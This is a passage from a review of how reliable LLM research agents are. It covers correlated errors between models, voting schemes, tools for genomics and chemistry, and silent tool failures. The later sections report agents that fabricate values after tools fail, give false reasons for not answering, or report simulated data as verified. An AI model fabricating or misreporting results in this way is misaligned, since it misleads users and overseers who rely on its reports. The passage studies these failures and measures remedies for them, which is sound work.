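$$pq + \varphi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

The table applies this to the ten-step run, with $p = 0.05$, $q = 0.2$ and a synthesis step that fails 20% of the time:

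| Correlation $\varphi$ | Errors caught | All ten steps right | Whole run right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 76% | 61% |
| 0.46 (the maximum) | 0% | 60% | 48% |

Even at a correlation of 0.2, the checker misses more than half of the errors, and at the maximum correlation it catches none.

Using a different model as the checker may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it tended to overrate those weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes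 as correct.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with what it gives as the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The paper did not measure how well models check a step in a research run, and checking a result can be easier than producing it. Still, its findings are a reason not to assume by default that different models' errors are independent.

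Asking more models runs into the same limit. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that $n$ voters whose answers have a correlation of $\gamma$ are equivalent to about $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$ independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\gamma$. At a correlation of 0.77, a thousand voters would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Voting can still converge on the right answer if the influences voters share never make the wrong answer more likely than the right one. If they do, voting makes the result worse. *DIANOIA* (2026) notes that majority voting amplifies errors on problems a model gets right less than half the time.

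The best checks therefore don't rely on a model to evaluate the answer. A program that parses SMILES strings can reject one with an unclosed ring, however plausible it looks. But it would accept GPT-4o's string from the earlier example if that string encodes a valid but incorrect molecule.

### Errors that look fine at the time

If the cut-off in the inhibitor example excludes the lightest compound, every later step will still run correctly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes such failures, where a missing filter, a wrong ID or a biased search early in a run leads to results that are consistent with one another but false. A checker that sees only the current step is unlikely to find the error.

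Later steps may turn up evidence of an earlier error, but agents often fail to use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on general questions rather than scientific ones. In the runs from the main dataset, the original error typically occurred 18% of the way through. Evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run ended in 68 of the 95 runs, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, a verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

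An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. In the formula, $d$ counts only errors that the system both catches and repairs. These figures make checking look worse than it is, because the sample leaves out runs that agents rescued. A language model also produced the annotations, although it placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs where Wang and colleagues could compare them.

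A wrong split is worse still, because the later steps may all be correct answers to the wrong question. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task instructions or the rule for when to stop. In ten, it began when a manager passed on a garbled or different task, so the agents working on it never saw the real question. If the split is right 90% of the time, the earlier 72% falls to 65%, and checking the individual steps won't recover the difference.

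### A million steps without an error

The strongest result in favour of splitting comes from Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving $D$ disks takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had usually managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

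Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate model call:

1. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. The model returns one move and the resulting position.
2. The scaffold discards answers that are longer than about 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these are signs that the model has become confused.
3. It keeps collecting answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other. That answer becomes the input to the next call.

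Suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$, where $p > 0.5$, and that all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. The probability of completing $s$ moves without an error is

$$P = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a system that accepts the first answer has almost no chance of finishing without an error. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, $s$, so the total number of votes grows as $s \ln s$.

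Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle without a mistake using a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, with $k = 3$. The error rate per move also stayed stable as they added disks, which fits the argument for small contexts. But the small steps worked because of the voting. They also made the voting affordable, since the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each call. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) also attributes the result to the combination of splitting and cross-checking.

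Errors were mostly, but not always, independent. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two runs of GPT-4.1-mini never failed on the same move. In the full run, however, move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The scaffold listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and the sample wrong answers misread the bottom disk of one peg as its top disk. These answers proposed the same illegal move but gave different resulting positions, so they counted as separate candidates and the votes for that move were split.

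An open scientific question lacks most of what made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps, so MAKER never had to decide how to split the problem. They describe the experiment as a test of execution rather than insight. Each call also received everything it needed to find the one correct move. A research agent may not know which database to search or how many steps it will need, and the evidence it needs may be missing.

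Voting is less useful there too. If a database lacks a compound, asking the same question ten times will return the same incomplete list. Votes on open-ended answers are also hard to count, because two correct explanations may share few words. *DIANOIA* reports this problem even for computer code, where different programs can be equally correct.

Meyerson and colleagues also tested a version in which models write the splits and vote on them. With a large enough $k$, it solved every five-digit multiplication problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. That is a step towards open questions, but multiplication still has exact answers and known ways to break it up. In practice, using a tool would be the better choice for both multiplication and Towers of Hanoi, since an agent could do the first with one calculator call and the second with a short program.

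## Do models answer more truthfully with scientific tools than from memory?

The most direct test of the arguments for lookup and code is to give the same model the same questions with and without tools. Many studies come close but also change something else, such as the base model, the prompt or the grading.

### Looking up genes

*GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) connected Codex, an OpenAI language model for writing code, to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). The prompt contained worked examples of database calls, each written as a web address followed by an arrow. When Codex wrote an address and an arrow, the scaffold treated this as a tool call and fetched the page.

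One of these examples shows how to find the official symbol of a gene that some papers call LMP10. The first call searches the gene database for "LMP10" and returns three record numbers. The second fetches those records: a mouse gene, the human gene PSMB10, and an old entry that PSMB10 has replaced. The human record lists LMP10 as an alias, so the answer is PSMB10. The model has to choose the right record, but it doesn't need to remember the alias.

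The test was GeneTuring, a benchmark of short genomics questions. Jin and colleagues used nine of its tasks, with 50 questions each. Several of them concern SNPs, positions in the genome where a single DNA letter varies between people. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Type of task | Example | GeneGPT | New Bing | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene names | What is the official symbol of LMP10? | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
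| Locations | Which chromosome is this SNP on? | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gene functions | Which genes are related to this disease? | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| DNA sequences | Which species does this sequence come from? | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All nine tasks | | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Web search helped Bing's chatbot answer questions about gene functions because many web pages discuss them. The chatbot scored close to zero on questions about SNPs and DNA sequences, which rarely appear on ordinary pages.

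GeneGPT's answers had to match names and locations exactly. On the disease task, it earned credit for the share of the correct genes it found, and it got half a mark for matching a sequence to the right human chromosome but the wrong position. Jin and colleagues took the other systems' scores from the benchmark's creators, who had graded by hand and probably more leniently, so the grading didn't favour GeneGPT. However, GeneGPT also had a different base model and a prompt full of examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.98 against 0.05 on SNP locations.

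Jin and colleagues also wrote 150 questions that take several steps, such as finding the function of the gene linked to SNP rs1241371358. GeneGPT answered this one in two steps, first finding the gene, LRRC23, then using the record number from that result to look up what the gene does. GeneGPT averaged 0.50 on the multi-step questions, compared with 0.24 for Bing. All 29 of its errors on the SNP-to-function questions came from misreading the database's output. On questions that began with a DNA sequence, 30 of the 38 errors came from giving the right tool the wrong input. Later systems, including those in *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) and *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), divide this kind of work among several agents.

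### Small models and malformed requests

GeneGPT's method relied on a large base model. Hong and Trejo Banos (2025) ran it on smaller models in *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)*, and accuracy fell and varied widely. Some small models wrote malformed web addresses, and some failed to extract the answer from the returned page.

Their own agent leaves less to the model:

1. The model classifies the question, for example as a gene alias or a SNP location.
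2. The scaffold retrieves a plan that people have written for that type of question.
3. The model extracts the inputs, such as the gene's name.
4. Ordinary code builds the web address and calls the database.
5. The model finds the answer in the result and puts it into a readable form.

Most models with 3 to 10 billion parameters scored between 85% and 97% on GeneTuring with this design. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest of all 50 models, at 98%. Accuracy dropped sharply below 3 billion parameters, to 69% for a model with 2 billion and 39% for one with 1 billion. The 1-billion-parameter model still scored higher than any model answering from memory, including very large ones.

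The 98% isn't comparable with GeneGPT's original 83%, because Hong and Trejo Banos corrected outdated answers, excluded 2% of the questions and specified a reference genome, which removed the need for half marks on chromosome positions. They did apply the new answer key to all three methods. GeneGPT's method also did well on large models, so the extra structure mainly helped small ones.

This is some evidence for splitting the work, since both methods use the same databases. But the newer agent also replaces some of the model's choices with code and follows plans written for these types of question. Hong and Trejo Banos also designed it for small models but ran GeneGPT's prompt unchanged.

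A version of the system without a language model can answer all nine types of question, and was used to check the answer key. This works because many of GeneTuring's answers come from the same databases that the tools query. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a model can send a question to the right database and copy the result. It is a fair test of lookup, but it provides little evidence about how models handle questions whose answers aren't in a database.

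### Has the gap narrowed?

From memory, newer models are more accurate about well-documented genes, but they still do badly with rare identifiers. In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) expanded the GeneTuring benchmark to 1,600 questions and graded 48,000 answers by hand. In one task, models must give a gene's usual symbol from its Ensembl database identifier. GPT-4o gave false answers to 99% of these questions without web access and correct answers to 99% with it.

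Web access made almost no difference to the SNP questions, probably because many SNPs are too rare to appear on public web pages. Shang and colleagues then built SeqSnap, which connects GPT-4o to the NCBI databases. SeqSnap answered every SNP location question correctly and matched 92% of DNA sequences to the right human chromosome, a task on which most models without database access scored close to zero.

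SeqSnap still had a high rate of false answers when converting Ensembl identifiers, despite its database connection. Its published workflow includes calls for SNPs and DNA sequences but doesn't mention one for gene names, so GPT-4o may have answered gene-name questions from memory.

Joy and Su (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks* by keeping the base model fixed. Their system retrieves statements from about 60 biomedical sources and adds them to the prompt. On GeneTuring's gene–disease questions, this raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33% to 77% and GPT-4o's from 56% to 80%. GPT-4o gained less because it already knew more. ChatGPT scored 0.31 on this task in 2023, although with different grading.

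These gains show the value of giving a model the right evidence, not of letting it choose its own tools. The researchers had already identified the drugs and diseases in each question, the scaffold sent fixed types of query about them, and the model only read the results. When Joy and Su ran GeneGPT's method on GPT-4o mini, it scored 29% or 32% depending on the prompt, slightly below the plain model.

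The second set of questions was about which gene matters most in how a given drug treats a given disease. GPT-4o scored 69.8% from memory and 78.6% with the retrieved statements, which corrected 119 wrong answers but made 49 correct ones wrong. With GeneGPT's method, GPT-4o scored only 42.7% to 44.0%. The method's worked examples cover gene names, SNPs, diseases and DNA sequences but not drugs, so its calls probably returned little useful information. On a third set of questions, which asked for a drug that acts on a particular biological process, retrieval made no reliable difference.

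Results for newer models are sparse. On *GenomeQA* (2026), a different benchmark about interpreting DNA sequences, GPT-5.1 with thinking mode on and no tools scored 61% on two-option questions, where guessing would score about 50%, and 52% on multiple-choice questions. Models from late 2026 may do better, but the theory in the previous section predicts that SNP numbers and similar identifiers will be among the last facts a model learns reliably.

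### ChemCrow: experts and a model disagree

ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that first appeared in 2023, gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools for tasks such as planning syntheses and checking safety. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared it with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks. Four expert chemists graded the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness. A separate instance of GPT-4, in the role of a teacher, also graded them.

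The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports human-graded scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. The model grader rated plain GPT-4 higher. According to Bran and colleagues, it rewarded fluent answers that looked complete and did not detect the false chemistry in them. It was told to judge whether an answer addressed the task and followed a sound thought process, and it lacked the knowledge to check the facts.

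Both systems used GPT-4, and the chemists rated their reasoning about equally, which suggests that ChemCrow's advantage came mostly from better facts. GPT-4 without tools did better on a few easy tasks, such as planning the synthesis of paracetamol, where it could probably recall a full answer from its training data. However, the study used only 14 tasks, which Bran and colleagues had designed with chemists to test the use of chemistry tools, so it couldn't show how often tools would help with ordinary chemistry questions.

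### ChemToolAgent: large gains and some losses

Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, tested this on a much larger scale. Their agent runs a ReAct loop with 29 tools, of which 16 are new and six are improved versions of ChemCrow's. They compared it with its own base models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 14 types of specialised task and three sets of exam-style questions. These are some of the results, in per cent correct:

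| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Specialised tasks* | | | | |
| Systematic name to SMILES | 0 | 64 | 10 | 68 |
| SMILES to systematic name | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predict a reaction's product | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Find starting materials for a product | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Predict side effects | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Predict whether a compound inhibits HIV | 86 | 94 | 88 | 92 |
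| *General chemistry* | | | | |
| School and college questions (MMLU) | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculations (SciBench) | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Graduate questions (GPQA) | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

The gains were largest on tasks the base models could hardly do. With tools, the two models scored almost the same on most specialised tasks, because the tools largely determined the answers. This limited the agent's accuracy to roughly that of its tools. A conventional prediction model with no language model scored 78% on predicting reaction products and 42% on predicting starting materials, the same as the agent running on GPT-4o.

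In the test by Runcie and colleagues, GPT-5 got 43.7% of systematic chemical names right from memory. Tools may therefore add less to newer models on such tasks than they did to GPT-4o, although the two models were tested on different molecules.

On the exam-style questions, tools lowered the score in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Claude on college calculations, where it could run Python code. The sets are small (70 questions from MMLU and 93 from GPQA), but averaging over three runs removes some of the noise.

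A chemist helped classify the errors of the GPT-4o version. On the specialised tasks, more than 99% of 102 errors came from tools that returned wrong results. On the MMLU questions, more than 90% of 64 errors came from the model's own reasoning.

One of these questions asks what is left after 1 gram of rubidium reacts with 1 gram of bromine. The agent ran Python code and correctly found about 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine. Two rubidium atoms react with each bromine molecule, so the agent calculated that the rubidium would use up 0.00585 moles of bromine. That is less than the amount available, so some bromine must be left over. The agent stated these numbers but wrongly concluded that the bromine would run out first.

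Yu and colleagues suggest that tools might make such mistakes more common because the model has to switch between understanding the question, choosing tools and reading their output, and because some of that output may confuse it. The ChemToolAgent study didn't test either explanation directly. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) calls the downside of using tools a "tool-use tax" and examines it in questions that contain distracting text.

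Adding worked examples to the prompt removed some of the loss. With five examples each, the agent running on Claude scored 82.9% on the MMLU questions and plain Claude scored 78.6%. The agent running on GPT-4o still scored lower than its base model, at 75.7% compared with 79.0%. At least part of the loss therefore seems to depend on how well a model handles the agent's format, which newer models may do better.

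### Newer models with a simulator

Tests from 2026 show the same split between problems that a tool can solve and problems that depend on interpretation. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions that require PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. The agent has to write an input file, run the simulation, find the right number in the output and choose one of four answers.

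The researchers also tested whether extra reasoning could replace the simulator. They asked the models to think step by step without tools, which made the output of two of them 29 and 140 times as long. Across five models, this changed accuracy by between −4 and +8 points. The simulator added much more, even compared with the better of the two scores without it:

| Model | Best score without the simulator | Score with the simulator | Earlier correct answers kept |
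|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 84.0% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 72.5% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 54.0% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 59.0% |

The last column covers questions that the model had answered correctly without tools or step-by-step prompting. Each agent got 10 to 32 of these wrong with the simulator. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tools can cause new errors as well as correct old ones.

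That may overstate the harm, because many of the earlier correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Always choosing the most common letter would have scored 31.5%, not far below the models' scores. If the models had only been guessing, each agent would answer about the same share of those questions correctly as it does overall. Four of the five agents did almost exactly that, but GPT-5.4 got a smaller share right, so it is the most likely to have lost correct answers that weren't guesses.

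A sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, fell from 40.5% to 23.5% with the simulator when the scaffold returned only an outline of the output and the model had to request the relevant lines. It often used up its 24 steps before answering. When the scaffold put the output directly into the context, the score rose to 47.0%.

General-purpose tools helped much less with questions about laboratory evidence. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,116 questions about spectra, microscope images and other experimental results. The best model without tools, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%. Of eleven models run with web search, ten of which also had a code interpreter, the best scored 56.1%. The difference is about 13 questions, and the interfaces may have differed between the runs. The models had no specialised programs for analysing the images or spectra, so the result doesn't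 show whether those would help.

### Accuracy and hallucination

Tools helped most when the answer was in a database, or when a program could calculate it or predict it well. They helped little or did harm when they didn't cover the question, or when the hard part was interpreting evidence. Most of these comparisons tested one agent or a fixed pipeline, so they are better evidence for using lookup and code than for splitting questions among several agents.

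These studies also mostly measured accuracy, which can exaggerate or hide a change in hallucination. Exact-match scoring gives zero to both a false answer and "I don't know". Gemini 3 Flash's low score came largely from unfinished runs, so it doesn't show that the simulator made the model state more falsehoods.

Shang and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if the model understood the question but answered completely wrongly, and they recorded admissions of inability separately. Without database access, models often responded that they couldn't match a DNA sequence to a genome. Database access greatly improved accuracy on that task, but much of the improvement came from replacing these admissions rather than false answers. Admissions of inability were rare when models converted gene identifiers, so GPT-4o's improvement with web access on that task came from replacing false answers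 with correct ones.

Even this measure covers only the answer to a short question. Most of the other tests graded only a gene symbol, a molecule or a multiple-choice letter, not the explanation around it. ChemCrow's chemists read whole answers, but for only 14 tasks. *Leveraging Large Language Models and Agent-Based Systems for Scientific Data Analysis* (Peasley, 2025) also evaluated written answers, from an agent that analyses mental-health data. GPT-4 compared them with the correct statistical results and rated 80.3% as correct. The study had no model without tools for comparison, so that figure can't show how much the tools helped.

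## What happens when the agent calls the wrong tool, or the tool is wrong?

A tool call can go wrong before any tool runs, because the model writes the call. It may name a tool that doesn't exist, add an input the tool doesn't have, or fill in a value of the wrong type. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) gives examples such as a call to `wipe_disk` from an agent that only has `delete_file`, and a money transfer with "all of it" as the amount.

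Iyer tried to provoke ten models into naming nonexistent tools, using 60 prompts per model. Some providers offer an interface that steers the model towards the listed tools and their schemas (machine-readable descriptions of the inputs each tool accepts). With this interface, the models named a nonexistent tool 3 times in 600 prompts. When they wrote their calls as free text, as many agents built on open models do, they named one 34 times.

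Larger models weren't reliably better. Mistral's 675-billion-parameter model made some kind of error on 55% of the free-text prompts, and its 8-billion-parameter model on 45%. Claude Opus 4.8 made errors on 13%. It made none with the stricter interface, partly because it called no tool on 70% of the prompts in that setting. These error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since Iyer wrote the prompts to cause errors.

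A scaffold can catch a call to a nonexistent tool by checking the call against its list of tools. It is harder to catch a call to a real tool that doesn't suit the question. If a toxicity predictor and a solubility predictor both accept a SMILES string, a call to the wrong one looks valid. Iyer scripted 400 calls that combined one tool's name with another tool's inputs, and 15% of them passed a schema check. The share could be higher in chemistry, where many tools take the same input.

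Tool names also affect which tool a model chooses. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which chose a wrong or unavailable tool in about 19% and 23% of cases. Replacing the right tool with an equivalent one under another name raised these rates to 48% and 50%. Five published methods for reducing these errors worked on the original tools but made the average across six versions of the tools slightly worse. A low error rate on one set of tools may therefore not carry over to a laboratory that names its tools differently.

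### Does training a model to reason make it invent tools?

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether models admit that they lack the tool they need. They took 296 tools and wrote questions that nobody could answer without the matching tool, such as a request for the current time in a particular town. In one version of the test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another language model judged whether the response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one. These are some of the hallucination rates:

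| Model | No tools | Only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason before calling tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

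Both trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B had the same data and rewards, so Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning. But the version that reasoned also learned the training task much better, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.28. Some of the increase may come from learning more thoroughly that tool calls earn rewards. Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised the hallucination rates, which is harder to explain this way.

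The researchers tried two remedies on the version that reasoned. An instruction not to use tools that weren't provided barely lowered the hallucination rate without tools, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered it to 55.8%, still well above the original model's 34.8%. This training also cut the score on the training task from 0.45 to 0.34.

The effect was much smaller in the newer Qwen3 models when no tools were available, and the study included no model above 32 billion parameters. Reasoning helped, however, when Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made tools fail on purpose in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. The rate of fabricated answers rose by 8.3 percentage points when they stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning. Reasoning may therefore make a model call tools too readily, but also help it recognize faulty results.

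### How many tools should an agent see?

A long list of tools makes the choice harder and can exceed the limit that some interfaces set. In *SAGE*, Strehlow, Küster and colleagues (2026) compared ways to organise 102 tools, when OpenAI's limit was 128. The tools, which belonged to 15 groups, were for warehouses, offices and music playlists. In the simplest arrangement that used the model's built-in tool calling, one model was given all 102. In the divided arrangement, an orchestrator split the request among sub-agents that each had one group of tools, and further model calls checked and combined their results.

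A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The single model scored higher than the divided system, by 4.68 to 4.16 on requests that needed one tool and by 4.20 to 3.71 on requests that needed several. The divided system also took two to three times as long and made many unnecessary calls.

The divided system did use 18% fewer tokens, because each sub-agent read only its own tool descriptions. That saving should grow with the number of tools, and dividing them also gets around the limit of 128. The test used only 102 tools, so a single model could still access all of them. The divided system also added several planning and checking stages, so its lower score doesn't show that seeing fewer tools was itself harmful.

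Strehlow and colleagues expect problems with dividing tools among sub-agents when the sub-agents have similar abilities or a task requires them to interact a lot. The orchestrator received only the names of the sub-agents and their tools, not the descriptions. In a research agent, two chemistry sub-agents might both have a tool called `search_compound`, one for measured properties and one for predicted ones, and the orchestrator would have little basis for choosing between them.

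Overlapping tool names can also confuse a single model. Iyer merged tools from several servers into one list, in which some tools had identical names, and asked the ten models to state which server each call was for. They made 154 errors, 114 of which involved a name shared by two servers. Claude Opus 4.8 got 57% of the prompts wrong. A scaffold can prevent some of these errors by giving every tool a unique name.

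### Wrong results from calls that seem to work

Sometimes the model calls a suitable tool but invents an input value. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database of people for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The search returned 28,417 people when the seniority was set to `vp`, but no people and no error message when it was set to `vice_president`, because the database didn't recognise that term. A research agent could get the same result by searching for "human" proteins in a database that lists them under "Homo sapiens".

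The agent may mistake the empty result for a finding. Li and colleagues gave 12 models everyday requests and tracked what happened after such failures. The models noticed the problem in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41%, they told the user that no matching records existed. A wrongly formatted filter instead produced too many results. When the company size was entered as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the database ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

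Scientific databases have similar problems. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 biological databases that agents can reach through a collection called ToolUniverse. The researchers confirmed 91 cases in which a call seemed to work but information was missing or misleading. They traced 52 of these to the database's interface for other programs and 25 to the code connecting the database to the agent. These numbers don't show how common such failures are, because the researchers tested cases where they already suspected a problem.

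ClinVar is a database of genetic variants and their effects on health. Several laboratories may classify the same variant, and ClinVar records which submissions count towards the overall classification. In one case, the code connecting an agent to ClinVar dropped this information, so the agent couldn't tell which submissions counted. In another case, a database of microscope data capped the number of results it returned, and the agent treated them as complete.

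Outdated records are another source of error. The search for the gene LMP10 described earlier returned an old record alongside the current one, and an agent that picked the old record would have received a valid but superseded answer.

An agent can easily mistake predictions for measurements because both arrive as ordinary tool output. In *ChemAmp*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that Uni-Mol v2, a program that predicts molecular properties, was right only 58% of the time about whether a compound enters the brain from the blood. An agent that wrote "this compound enters the brain" on that basis would present a weak prediction as a fact. AMPSphere, a catalogue of possible antimicrobial peptides, shows the predicted probability of antimicrobial activity on its website, but Singh and colleagues found that it leaves this number out of the data that agents receive. Without it, an agent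 could easily describe a candidate as a proven antimicrobial.

### How often agents pass on faulty results

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call simulated tools that never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value anyway, or gave a false reason for not answering. Nearly all the dishonest responses stated a value.

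| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Explicit error or timeout | 0.0% |
| Data cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Required field missing | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

Every row except the top one describes a result that the tool marked as successful. The model was most likely to make an error when something appeared where the value should have been, even if it was meaningless.

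Kaynar and colleagues tested longer tasks with real files and databases. They ran four agents 2,100 times with a planned fault in each run, and 17.3% of the runs ended in a fabricated answer. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across all agents, the rate was 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data. For example, one agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct figure was 48,750.

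That 38.3% is far above the 3.5% for cut-off data in Sethi and colleagues' test, probably because the missing part was much less obvious. A model can still compute a believable total from half a table, but it has nothing to report if a record ends before the requested value.

### ChemAmp: correcting one tool with another

ChemAmp, originally called ChemHAS, starts from the problem that chemistry tools make prediction errors, which later steps then build on. It tries to correct a tool's output before the rest of the run uses it:

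1. It wraps a prediction tool in an agent running on GPT-4o, which can call the tool and question its output.
2. It gives this agent to a new agent as a tool, alongside the original one, and repeats this until the score on a few practice examples stops improving.
3. It combines the best tool or agent found so far with each of the next best ones, keeps the best combination, and continues while the score rises.

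In one example, the agent had to write the SMILES string of cyclopropane, a plain ring of three carbon atoms. The first tool returned `CC1(C)CC1`, which has two extra carbon atoms attached to the ring. The agent noticed the mistake and called a second tool, which returned the correct string, `C1CC1`. This worked because GPT-4o could already recognize cyclopropane's structure. With an unfamiliar molecule, it might detect that two tools disagree but be unable to identify the correct one.

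The table compares error rates for the best single tool and the stacked agents:

| Task | Best single tool | Stacked agents |
|---|---|---|
| Write a molecule's SMILES string from a description | 68% | 62% |
| Predict molecular properties (average of five tests) | 26% | 19% |
| Predict a reaction's product | 9% | 10% |

Stacking helped most where the original tools were weak and didn't help where one tool was already good. The evidence is limited, since each task had only 100 test questions and the researchers reported only their best results. A drop from 68 errors to 62 could be due to chance. Even after stacking, most of the molecules generated from descriptions were wrong, so a research agent would still need to treat them as guesses.

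### What schema checks and retries catch

| Failure | Does a schema check catch it? | Does repeating the call help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent tool or wrong type of input | Yes | Only if the model corrects the call |
| Real tool that doesn't suit the question | Usually not, if the inputs fit | No |
| Timeout or brief network fault | No, but the error is visible | Often |
| Term that the database doesn't recognise | Only if the schema lists the allowed terms | No |
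| Incomplete or outdated data | Only if a required field is missing | Rarely |
| Wrong prediction in a valid format | No | Rarely |

Better schemas can turn some hidden failures into visible ones. In one part of the *SilentProbe* experiments, an input's description gave only examples of the allowed terms, and the models used a wrong term in all 88 attempts. When Li, Guo and colleagues listed every allowed term in the schema, the models made no such mistake in 89 attempts. The researchers work at least partly for Monid, the company whose service they used to reach the databases, but the change is simple enough for others to test.

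Retries depend on the agent noticing a problem. When Kaynar and colleagues had a tool return incomplete or malformed data, the agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Repeating it wouldn't have fixed the data, because these faults were permanent.

Their remedy was a monitor that combined a stronger language model with ordinary code. The code checked whether the values in an answer appeared in the tool outputs, and it recalculated totals from the retrieved rows. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But the code can only compare an answer with what the tool returned, so if the tool returned half a table, recalculating the revenue would give the same wrong total of 32,000.

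Sethi and colleagues used a simpler method. They told the model to label the tool's result "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, which reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. Every result in their test was unusable, so the test couldn't measure how often the model would wrongly reject good data.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) also found that models need the option to decline to answer. Agents warned that a result looked faulty still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. This fell to 18.2% when the prompt allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", although individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. The same prompt had no effect when agents had no evidence of a fault.

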